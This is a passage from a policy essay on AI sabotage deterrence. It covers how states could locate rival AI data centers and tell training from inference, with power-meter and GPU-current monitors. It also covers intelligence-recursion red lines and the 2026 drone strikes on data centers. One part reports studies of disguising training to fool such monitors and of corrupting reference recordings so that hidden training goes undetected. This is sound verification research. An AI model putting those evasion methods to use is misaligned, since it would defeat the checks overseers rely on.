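How often either failure occurs depends on how much a country publishes, and the United States publishes a great deal. A Chinese analyst could assemble a good list of the leading American sites from permits, corporate reports and Epoch AI's database, much of it without buying satellite images. Keeping a very large American project secret would require suppressing documents that local governments routinely put online.

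China is less open, but it is less secretive about data centers than its reputation suggests, because officials and companies like to advertise them. People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) celebrates the data centers being built around Ulanqab and puts Inner Mongolia's total computing capacity at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, nearly four times what it was less than two years earlier. That equals about 180,000 or 370,000 H100s, depending on the number format used, so Horinger alone would supply between a fifth and nearly half of the region's total. Plans also leak. In September 2026, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek intended to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center under construction in Inner Mongolia. The project could eventually draw on the order of a gigawatt.

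Commercial publicity is weak evidence of what the Chinese government could conceal if it decided to. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington lacks the customer information it would need to know how China uses its computing power, and that one can only hope the U.S. government secretly has a credible estimate. China probably knows more about American sites than the United States knows about Chinese ones. That favors sabotage deterrence for now, because the United States has the largest sites and is the country most likely to be deterred. If China took the lead, Washington would have to rely on its less certain list of Chinese sites.

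## Knowing what a located data center is doing

Premise 2 requires a state to identify the site doing dangerous work while it can still act, which may be hard even if it has found every large data center in a rival country and has a reasonable estimate of the computing power at each. A large site may be training a new model, answering customers' questions or running AI systems that do research. It may do all three in the same week on the same chips.

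### The same chips, different work

Companies that train frontier models also sell access to them, and both take enormous amounts of computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Over that year, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between serving users and research and development, whereas the research share had been larger in 2024. Epoch AI inferred this shift from reported figures. The shift affected what OpenAI could achieve without changing any buildings or cooling towers.

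Research computing includes much more than final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three companies spent on computing for research with what they spent on the final training runs of the models they released. The final runs took 9.6% at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. If OpenAI's 2024 percentage also held in 2025, its final runs took about a twentieth of its total computing that year. A spy who learned that a site was "training" may therefore well have found an experiment rather than a final run.

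A site's owner also doesn't always decide what runs there. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch also estimates that a million H100-equivalents could handle dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. One campus the size of Colossus 2 could therefore hold several companies' projects, most of them harmless.

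Newer training methods have made training harder to distinguish from serving. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more common. *SortedRL* (2026), a paper on speeding up this process, reports that generating the attempts can take up to 70% of the computing when they run to as many as 16,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers generate these attempts with the same software that serves customers. According to *ReFlow* (2026), many recent systems generate text on one set of machines while another set updates the weights. A hall full of chips that only generate text could therefore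 be serving the public or supplying a training run in a neighboring hall.

An intelligence recursion would make it even harder to tell what a data center is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate such a recursion with 10,000 copies of one AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human pace. The copies would spend much of their time writing text and code, as copies of the same model do for paying customers, and they would start experiments like those human researchers already run.

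### Signals from the power supply

Training does leave one trace outside the site. The chips in a large run all pause together to exchange results, so the site's power draw swings up and down. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) lists these swings among the problems that AI campuses cause for electricity grids. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, issued an alert about such loads. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), the alert named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to force oscillations on the power system.

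Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested how well a verifier could use this rhythm to detect training. They simulated a data center whose power rises and falls about once a second and wrote a program that tracks the rhythm as it drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the program detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data. It wrongly flagged 1% of cases in which the site was running inference, which is the use of finished models.

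They then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step helped much. The most effective version hid the training in 73% of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the program still detected 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. In a small trial, the disguise also nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result.

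A spy could not count on getting such results. Kimpson and colleagues had to simulate the data because companies keep measurements of real facilities private. Their program recognizes a regular cycle, but other work, such as large batches of inference, can have one too. They also modeled runs in which all the chips work in sync. Reinforcement learning would probably be harder to recognize because most of the machines generate text at their own pace. Above all, the meter has to be on the site's own power supply, because elsewhere on the grid the site's cycle would be mixed with those of every other large load.

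Researchers can learn more by taking measurements closer to the chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Using five seconds of current readings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe to monitor current continuously and compared it with recordings of the work the operator had declared. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

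Even at that rate, a verifier with a probe on each of 100,000 chips would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. It would have to investigate only a sample, or act only when many chips triggered alarms together. The method also depends on clean reference recordings. Kimpson found that if the operator runs a little training while the verifier is making these recordings, the monitor can later miss hidden training without giving any sign of failure.

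Measurements inside the chip could be more direct, since training keeps changing the model's weights in memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a tool to detect those changes would take up to three years to develop, and warns that the number format a chip uses will not reliably distinguish training from inference. All these instruments need someone at the machine or the meter, so they suit inspections that a rival has accepted. A state practicing sabotage deterrence today has to rely mainly on spies.

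### Arnold's four problems

Internal documents obtained through espionage might show what a run is for, when it should finish and how well the model performs so far, none of which a power meter can measure. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such espionage to be fairly easy, because at most companies a compromised phone or workplace messaging system would be enough.

Jason Ross Arnold is much less confident. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that MAIM requires a view of rival projects that neither the United States nor China is likely to get. AI Frontiers is a magazine that Hendrycks himself edits. Arnold raises four problems:

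- **Weak proxies.** States can count chips and data centers, but a new algorithm, a new model architecture or a way of learning from less data could matter just as much.
- **Fast progress.** A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before a rival has a clear picture.
- **Many developers.** At least a dozen American laboratories build frontier models, with more in Europe and China, and many work at several sites.
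- **Spying that escalates.** The access a state needs to monitor a project would also let it steal the project's secrets, so the target has reason to treat monitoring as an attack.

As evidence for using proxies, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. The relationship holds across fifteen orders of magnitude, so computing is a very good guide when one project is a thousand times larger than another. It is a much poorer guide when a rival has to choose between two sites of similar size, because a better algorithm could easily outweigh the difference in chips.

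The number of developers may be a less serious problem than Arnold suggests. Epoch AI estimates that five American developers were each using between 0.6 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a bid for superintelligence needs that much computing, an intelligence agency can concentrate on a handful of companies. China is a harder target because, as Arnold points out, its leading firms have close ties to the government and it places few limits on counterintelligence at home. He thinks the lax security at American laboratories is starting to improve.

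The problem with spying has no technical solution. During the Cold War, the superpowers tacitly tolerated much of each other's espionage, and Arnold considers it an open question whether the United States and China would tolerate spying on their AI programs. He also expects both countries to spread false information to make their programs look less advanced. A state that fears sabotage has a strong reason to do this, and a rival that catches it will find its later reassurances hard to believe.

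Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold, as they did to RAND, that the danger comes from the AI race itself. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames MAIM for the danger, but it does not defend premise 2, because a deterrent aimed at particular projects is weaker when a state can learn less about them.

### The DeepSeek example

Arnold cites DeepSeek-R1 as an example of how proxies can fail. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released this reasoning model in January 2025, and Arnold writes that it cost considerably less than American frontier models and needed far less infrastructure. He also quotes a report in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

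The popular cost comparison was misleading because it set one Chinese training run against entire American budgets. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1, put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, assuming chips rented at $2 an hour each. DeepSeek stated that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. If DeepSeek's final runs took the same share of research computing as those of the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the total would have been roughly $25 million to $58 million, which is still small by American standards.

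DeepSeek was also building on others' work. Denain and Wu observe that a company behind the frontier can skip much of the experimenting because it can learn from the leaders what works. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed its own reasoning model, o1. R1 shows that a follower can get close to the leader cheaply, which is less alarming for sabotage deterrence than a follower overtaking the leader unseen.

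The example supports Arnold on computing. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100 but slower connections. By Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, a building that held only those chips would draw about 2 MW, a fifth of the power at which satellites can reliably identify a data center. A search for cooling towers could have missed it. But DeepSeek had published the number of chips and the details of its method weeks before R1 caused a shock, so at least part of the surprise came from people not reading what was public.

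### False positives and false negatives

A state that judges sites on incomplete evidence can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive, in which it takes a harmless site for a dangerous one, could lead to an unprovoked attack. Arnold imagines the United States watching China stockpile chips and concluding that China is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. A false negative, in which the state takes a dangerous site for a harmless one, could leave it facing a rival's superintelligence. This might happen if its spies missed a powerful new architecture.

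False positives are easy to underestimate because dangerous sites are rare. Suppose a rival has 50 large sites, exactly one of which is dangerous, and a state has a test that catches 90% of dangerous sites and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On average, the test will flag 0.9 dangerous sites and 10% of the 49 harmless ones, or 4.9. For any flagged site:

chance that it is dangerous = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 4.9) ≈ 16%

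About five out of six flagged sites are harmless, even though the test is right for nine sites out of ten. The table shows what happens when the state improves the test or narrows the search.

| Method | Sites flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged site is dangerous | Chance of missing the dangerous site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 5.8 | 16% | 10% |
| Test that catches every dangerous site | 5.9 | 17% | 0% |
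| Test that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless sites | 1.4 | 65% | 10% |
| Two independent tests that must agree | 1.3 | 62% | 19% |
| Original test on a shortlist of 10 sites | 1.8 | 50% | 10% |

Reducing false alarms greatly raises the chance that a flagged site is dangerous, while catching more dangerous sites hardly changes it. A second test also helps, but only if it fails for different reasons than the first. Two satellites that photograph the same new cooling towers amount to one test, whereas a satellite image and an intercepted contract may be nearly independent. However, requiring both tests to agree almost doubles the chance of overlooking a dangerous site. Knowing which companies lead and which sites they rent gives a state a shortlist, which is valuable if the dangerous site is really on it.

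The example assumes that there is a dangerous site to find, which favors the test. If there is only a 50% chance that one exists, a site flagged by the original test has about an 8% chance of being dangerous. False alarms also accumulate with repeated testing. If the state tests every site once a month and the errors are independent, it will flag about 35 of the 49 harmless sites at least once within a year.

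Using simulated power data, Kimpson and colleagues obtained much better rates than those in the example, with 96% detection and 1% false alarms. If 49 sites served customers and one secretly trained a model, a site flagged by their meter would have a 66% chance of being the one training. But training is an ordinary activity. If ten of the harmless sites were also training models, the meter would flag nearly all of them, and the chance that a flagged site was the dangerous one would fall to about 9%. A more accurate meter would not help much, because it would still not distinguish dangerous training from harmless training.

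The confidence a state needs depends on what it plans to do. A 16% chance could justify more spying, and perhaps mild, reversible sabotage. It would be a terrible basis for a missile strike, though a government that expected its next warning to come too late might consider one.

### The intelligence recursion as a red line

To decide which sites are dangerous, a state needs a rule about what it will not tolerate. For MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a rule against an intelligence recursion. The rule covers only fully autonomous AI research, not research in which AI assists people. A recursion that made research only ten times faster would fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

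MIRI objects that this line comes too late. If rivals wait until a developer starts using systems capable of a recursion, they are reacting "as late in the game as one could possibly react". Acceptable work, such as autonomous software development, may be a short step from a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal, in which case rivals would need extremely good monitoring and a very fast response.

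Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that would make a recursion possible, raises other difficulties. Progress in AI tends to be general. A model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too, so a ban on the dangerous ability would also block much of the useful progress that MAIM is supposed to allow. Even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws. They can also extend a model's abilities after the main training, by training it further or giving it tools. MIRI adds that a foreign government would have to make all these judgments from a distance.

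A developer might also approach the line so gradually that no single step seems to justify a response. Strategists call this salami slicing. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast this gradual approach with nuclear war, where a missile launch is unmistakable. If a company's researchers hand a few more tasks to AI every month, there may be no month in which research clearly becomes autonomous.

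MIRI also finds the plan for getting better information circular. Under MAIM, a state uses the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But the threat is to sabotage a rival that crosses a certain line, and the state cannot monitor that line until it has the inspections. To get around this, the state might have to threaten other targets, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, and its rival would have good reason to resist such threats as blackmail.

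Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months to years, which would leave time to act. But if research runs ten times faster, a rival would make two and a half years' worth of progress in the three months a state might need to confirm its suspicions. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that if a recursion proves too late a red line for intervening, the transparency they recommend would help states commit to earlier ones.

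Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work even when the line is vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also constrain people despite relying on vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold as ill-defined as "AGI" would not work, but they expect governments to clarify a vague one by talking. If talks fail, a developer would learn from mild sabotage that it had gone too far.

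The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks. The United States has been vague about how it would respond to one, but everyone would know if the grid went down, whereas a recursion may be hard to recognize. Courts can apply a vague word like "reasonable" because they judge afterwards, with evidence from both sides. A state considering sabotage has to judge beforehand, from whatever its spies have found. Vagueness may still restrain a cautious developer, who will stay well clear of anything that might cross the line, but it is much less useful to a state that has to decide whether a determined rival has crossed it.

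### Watching for the line in 2026

Rivals would have no time to react to very fast recursive self-improvement, and no obvious moment to react if it were slow. The evidence from 2026 looks more like the slow case. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organization were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. In June, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the agents were still putting in less effort than the humans. OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. By March 2028, the company hopes to have an automated researcher that can set its own research questions.

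These figures are hard to interpret even with OpenAI's help. In *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, written for the newsletter The Rundown AI, Mink points out that an agent-workday measures how long the software runs, not how much useful research it produces. More than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had more computing power, so it is hard to isolate the agents' contribution.

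Outside evaluators who had a company's cooperation also produced an estimate with a wide range. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing part of the research. The confidence interval ran from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and Anthropic redacted part of the report. A foreign intelligence service working from stolen fragments would be unlikely to produce a better estimate.

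Other evidence indicates that no company had crossed the line by late 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether frontier models could independently discover a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published but the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of its performance gains. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute published on November 30. Mowshowitz, however, thinks a simple extrapolation of the current pace puts full automation less than a year away.

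Assisted research differs from a recursion in the role people play, which is almost impossible to observe from outside a data center. If a company's managers stopped choosing the research questions and let the agents choose, the same chips could go on running the same kinds of experiment. The company's released models would not reveal the change either. Mink notes that frontier laboratories can use their strongest models internally before outsiders have access, so a rival that tests only released models may be measuring an older generation.

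A recursion might still have effects that others would notice. If it needed a large part of a company's computing, the company might have to take chips away from paying customers, who would face higher prices or tighter limits. Researchers' jobs would change, and some researchers would talk. These signs also have ordinary explanations, such as a chip shortage or a reorganization, so a state would need to see several signs at once and preferably have a source inside the company.

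For now, companies' own announcements reveal more than satellites do. Rivals could read in early September that the agents' share of effort at OpenAI had risen from less than half to about three quarters in roughly two months, because OpenAI chose to publish the numbers. OpenAI has called for a rule requiring all AI companies to disclose such progress. Without one, a government that relied on these announcements would depend on developers to keep publishing as they approached the point at which a rival might sabotage them.

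## Threatening a known site, and hardening it

Premise 3 assumes that once a rival has found a frontier training site and correctly judged its purpose, it has a way to stop the project. But damaging the site may not be enough, because a well-prepared developer can lose a building and continue elsewhere. Even a rival that could stop the project might be unwilling to risk retaliation or war. A developer that doubts the rival's ability or willingness to stop the project has less reason to hold back.

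### Attacks on data centers in 2026

Two wars in 2026 showed how easily an attacker can damage a large data center. On March 1, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli attack in February. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the strikes damaged the buildings, interrupted their power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the U.S. Naval War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, report that banks and payment platforms lost service. About a month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran declared 18 technology companies legitimate military targets.

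AWS told its customers six months later that some of the loss was permanent, according to Connor Martin's October 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The company had concluded in September that it could not restore data and resources that existed only at two of the damaged sites. Most customers, however, had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach.

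In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers belonging to Yandex, sometimes called Russia's Google. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centers. People across Russia had trouble sending email, making payments and navigating. The sites also housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which ran on Nvidia A100 chips that Russia will find hard to replace. Days later, Ukraine hit a data center that Russia's largest bank was building. Martin expects the strikes to set Russian AI back further but to have minimal effect on the global race, because Russia is years behind.

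These were commercial cloud sites attacked in wars that were already under way, so neither Iran nor Ukraine had to decide whether a data center was worth starting a war over. Both countries were close enough to reach their targets with drones. Two of the Yandex sites also did AI work, but none of the sites was a frontier training site, and neither attacker was trying to stop a bid for superintelligence. Iranian state media said Iran attacked the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

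The attacks are good evidence that data centers are fragile but weaker evidence about deterrence, because the fighting makes it impossible to isolate how the United States or Russia responded to the loss of the data centers. What is known is not encouraging, since Russia and Ukraine traded strikes on data centers, and in mid-October Iran's security chief threatened more attacks on Gulf sites if fighting resumed.

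The Amazon customers' recovery also matters for premise 3. Companies that had copied their data elsewhere lost some time, but any that kept everything in one building could lose it for good. An AI developer can likewise store copies of a half-trained model's weights at another site. It would then lose computing power in an attack, but little of its training progress.

### How much an attacker would have to reach

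Iran and Ukraine each attacked a few data centers within reach of their drones. The United States and China are across the Pacific from each other, and each has many more sites to hit. Mazarr, a deterrence specialist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this makes MAIM's basic threat unbelievable, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He had raised the objection earlier with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025).

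The number of targets depends on what the attacker wants to stop. The world has hundreds of data centers above 10 MW, many of them in the United States. A state trying to end all advanced AI work in the United States could therefore face hundreds of sites, plus their suppliers. Stopping a single project would involve fewer targets, because only a handful of American companies have enough computing power to lead, and each is likely to do its most demanding work at a few very large sites.

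A state needs good intelligence to shorten the list of sites it must threaten. If it can't tell which company is ahead, or which of that company's sites matters, it has to threaten many sites to be sure of including the right one. So if premise 2 fails, premise 3 is harder to satisfy. A developer could also deliberately lengthen the list by splitting its project over many sites.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that laboratories and chip supply chains are exposed too, so an attacker doesn't have to bomb hundreds of buildings. It could, for example, corrupt a training run through a compromised employee or interfere with the supply of new chips. Mazarr's objection applies mainly to the upper part of the escalation ladder and doesn't rule out sabotage by spies and hackers.

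The exposures are real but not equally useful to a state that must act quickly. Interrupting chip production would not affect chips already installed, so it would work best years before a dangerous project, when a state has the least evidence that one is coming. Much of the supply chain also runs through third countries, above all Taiwan, and an attack there would bring them into the conflict. Poor security at laboratories can improve greatly within a year.

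### Delaying a project or stopping it

MIRI accepts that rivals could damage AI projects but doubts that they could do enough to make one fail. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training, so they would plausibly notice interference long before the run finished. They could then resume from the last version saved before the sabotage. If they were slow to notice, they would lose more work, but they would still have their chips and staff.

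Cyberattacks that destroy equipment could do more lasting harm. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. MIRI notes that even this successful attack probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

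MIRI expects an attack on AI chips to face additional obstacles. The chips for a large project may be of different types and belong to different organizations, so a method that worked at one site might fail at the next. Operators who noticed the attack could turn off the power before it spread. Even physical strikes did not stop AI development in the tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen.

Growth in computing power makes any single attack less effective. Suppose that a country's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, the rate at which Epoch AI has seen the world's largest site grow, and that a rival destroys a share of it in one day. If new chips keep arriving on the original schedule, the time needed to regain the earlier capacity is:

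months to recover = 7 × log₂(1 + share destroyed)

The table also shows how far behind its original schedule the country would be a year after the attack.

| Share of computing destroyed | Time to regain earlier capacity | Lag after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 months | 1.7 months |
| 90% | 6.5 months | 3.2 months |
| 100% | 7 months | 3.7 months |

Even total destruction would set a country back only seven months if it doubles its capacity in that time, because it would already be about to install as many chips as it had lost. This estimate favors the defender because it assumes that the new chips have somewhere to go, that investors and insurers aren't scared off, and that the rival attacks only once. If capacity doubled every 14 months instead, the recovery times would double too. A rival could keep attacking new sites as they opened, but that would mean fighting a long war.

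The developer could also concentrate its remaining chips on research. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve users. If it had lost the other half, it could in principle have continued its research at full strength by cutting off its customers. A government that considered the project vital could also give it chips from other companies. Some advances do not need large concentrations of chips, which is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, think deterrence would slow AI progress rather than permanently halt it.

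Even a delay of a few months could matter, because the United States and China are perhaps only months apart. An attack that set the leader back half a year might eliminate its lead. But the attacker would have to lose less computing to the leader's retaliation than the leader lost to the attack, and it would have to act in time. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it.

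Deterrence by denial depends more on the developer's expectations than on the length of the delay. MIRI acknowledges that cautious leaders might abandon a project if they were nearly certain to lose an enormous investment. But leaders who expected superintelligence to bring world dominance would probably accept a seven-month delay and try again.

### The will to attack

A credible threat also requires the will to carry it out despite the consequences. The consequences of covert sabotage may be tolerable, since the victim may not know who was responsible and may prefer not to admit what happened. The consequences of a missile strike on another nuclear power's territory would probably be harder to accept. Vogt and Kollars write that data centers inside the United States and China have some protection from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks" simply because of where they are.

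Ukraine's strikes show that a nuclear arsenal alone does not protect a country's data centers. But Russia had been attacking Ukraine for years, so Ukraine risked much less by hitting Yandex than the United States or China would by striking first in peacetime. Each of those two countries also depends on data centers that the other could attack in return.

An escalation ladder may help a state show its resolve. MIRI suggests that a rival could escalate one small step at a time until the developer took it seriously. But an early step proves little about a later one. A state that has corrupted a training run has shown that it is willing to use hackers, which many states already do, and the developer may still doubt that it would use missiles.

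Hendrycks and colleagues advise building data centers far from cities to keep an attack on one from growing into a wider war. A remote site also makes the threat of attack more credible. Destroying a data center in a crowded district could kill thousands of people and put the victim's government under great pressure to respond in kind, so the developer could reasonably doubt that its rival would go through with it. At a remote site, an attacker could hope to destroy the equipment while killing few people. This would also make the threat more tempting to carry out, which bears on premise 5.

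Developers are already moving in this direction for commercial reasons. According to Vogt and Kollars, 67% of planned new facilities in the United States are in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. But distance from a city only reduces deaths near the site, not disruption elsewhere. The loss of the Yandex data centers disrupted payments and navigation across Russia, and losing a remote American campus that also served customers could cause similar trouble far away. MAIM's advice would work better if developers also kept dangerous research apart from services that the public relies on, though they would lose some of the flexibility of running both on the same chips.

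A strike on a frontier training site will seem serious to the country it hits, wherever the site is. Such a site costs tens of billions of dollars, and a government may regard an attack on its territory as an act of war even if nobody dies. An attacker can make it easier for the victim to hold back from retaliating, but can't be sure that it will.

### An American proposal to plan for strikes

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, discussed such strikes openly. Its paper *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might affect the rivalry between the United States and China. The author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He asks what each government might do if AGI were imminent or already existed, but he doesn't predict that it will arrive soon.

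China might reach AGI first. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that the lagging state could try to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also considers military strikes on Chinese data centers, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French technology site Developpez, quotes his caveat that military strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

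Much of the press coverage made the proposal sound firmer than it was. In the executive summary, Stokes recommends "a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene", along with diplomatic channels with China and preparations to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI technology. At an online event the following week, he said American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

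The idea drew sharp criticism. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese-language news site, cites William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington. Hartung warned that strikes would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers, and said it would be extremely reckless to attack data centers because of how China might use them in the future. The commentary acknowledges that a think tank's report is not American policy, but argues that discussing such attacks in public poisons the atmosphere. It describes the data centers as civilian infrastructure and the danger as hypothetical.

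Wilkins places a line about bombing data centers "with conventional munitions" directly below the headline. This is consistent with Mazarr, since a state may have weapons that can destroy one building but be unable to reach hundreds of them in defended territory. CNAS's own analysis raises a more serious problem for a strike. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance and that its arrival might not be sudden or observable. If he is right, a president would have to risk nuclear war to prevent an advantage that might be modest, without being sure it was time to act.

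The proposal also differs from MAIM in whom it targets. Under MAIM, any state that races for dominance faces the threat of sabotage, including the United States, while Stokes's scenario is about American strikes on a China that has pulled ahead. For now the United States has the lead and the largest sites. An American debate about bombing Chinese data centers might lead Beijing to take sabotage more seriously, but it gives American developers no reason to slow down.

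### Burying a data center

A developer that takes the threat seriously can harden its sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favor more resilient AI infrastructure, whereas MAIM depends on keeping projects exposed. MAIM's proponents do not expect burial to solve the developer's problem. They estimate that a frontier data center deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as one on the surface and cost several hundred billion dollars, and they argue that it would be very hard to cool.

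Time is the most persuasive of these objections. Since a surface site takes about two years from shell to full operation, a buried one would take six to ten, and the leading sites would keep growing during that time. Even if growth slowed so much that the largest site doubled in size only every two years, a buried site that opened four years after a surface rival would be a quarter the size of the surface site its owner could have opened then instead. The owner could put newer chips in the finished halls, but the power and cooling would limit how many.

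A government that believed its survival was at stake could pay the cost of several hundred billion dollars over six to ten years, though it would be a heavy burden. For comparison, Brookings cites projections that capital spending by the largest cloud companies alone will pass a trillion dollars by 2027.

There is little public engineering evidence on cooling underground data centers at this scale. A commercial data center at Lefdal in Norway occupies a former olivine mine and cools its servers with water from a nearby fjord. Its developers have advertised a potential capacity of about 200 MW, roughly a fifth of the power that Colossus 2 uses. Lefdal shows that heat does not rule out underground computing on a substantial scale. It doesn't show that a builder could put a gigawatt data center under any mountain it chose, because Lefdal had an existing cavern and a large supply of cold water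 next door, which few places have.

Burial also protects some parts of a data center better than others. The chips can go under rock, but power and cooling usually need equipment on the surface. An attacker could stop the work by damaging that equipment, without reaching the chips. The owner would still have the chips, which are the most expensive part of the site, and could resume once it restored power and cooling. For an attacker that wants to end a project, this achieves much less than destroying the whole building.

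A developer could choose cheaper protection above ground, such as the reinforced construction, drone jamming and air defenses that Brookings lists. These are available but still expensive, and they may not reliably stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones or keep the power on. They might still matter between the United States and China, because a defense that stops a few missiles forces the attacker to send more, and a larger attack is harder to present as limited.

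### Keeping intruders out

Protection against hackers and spies may weaken MAIM more than burying a data center does, and a developer could install much of it sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility design that could protect finished AI models from the most capable states. It connects isolated parts of the system with data diodes, devices that let information travel only one way. Engineers would check the most sensitive components with formal methods, which prove mathematically that a component behaves as specified.

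The design is meant to meet Security Level 5, the highest level on RAND's scale for AI security. According to RAND, builders could start now with proven technology, although the next steps it recommends are detailed design and prototyping. The facility would be less convenient to use because it would have few outside connections, its software would be fixed, and very few people could enter. RAND recommends it for uses such as national security and emergency response rather than for general business.

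These limits are much easier to accept for a finished model than for one in training. A finished model only has to answer questions, so fixed software suits it. Researchers developing a new model change their code constantly, try new methods and move large amounts of data. A laboratory that followed the same rules might be safe from sabotage but too slow to compete. An intelligence recursion might ease this conflict between security and speed if AI systems did the research inside a sealed facility, though somebody would still have to check their work.

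Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect security to improve as governments become involved in frontier projects, possibly until covert sabotage is no longer feasible. MAIM would then depend on the threat of missile strikes, a situation they call "dangerously unstable". A rival that could no longer sabotage a training run covertly would have to choose between starting a war and doing nothing, and a developer might correctly guess that the rival would do nothing.

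Better computer security would also be harder for rivals to notice than excavation. A tunnel takes years to dig and may be visible from space, which gives a rival time to object. Rivals may discover an improvement in network security only when an attack fails. A state could therefore still believe it could sabotage a project after losing the means to do so, much as it might overlook a hidden site.

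### Iran's buried enrichment plants

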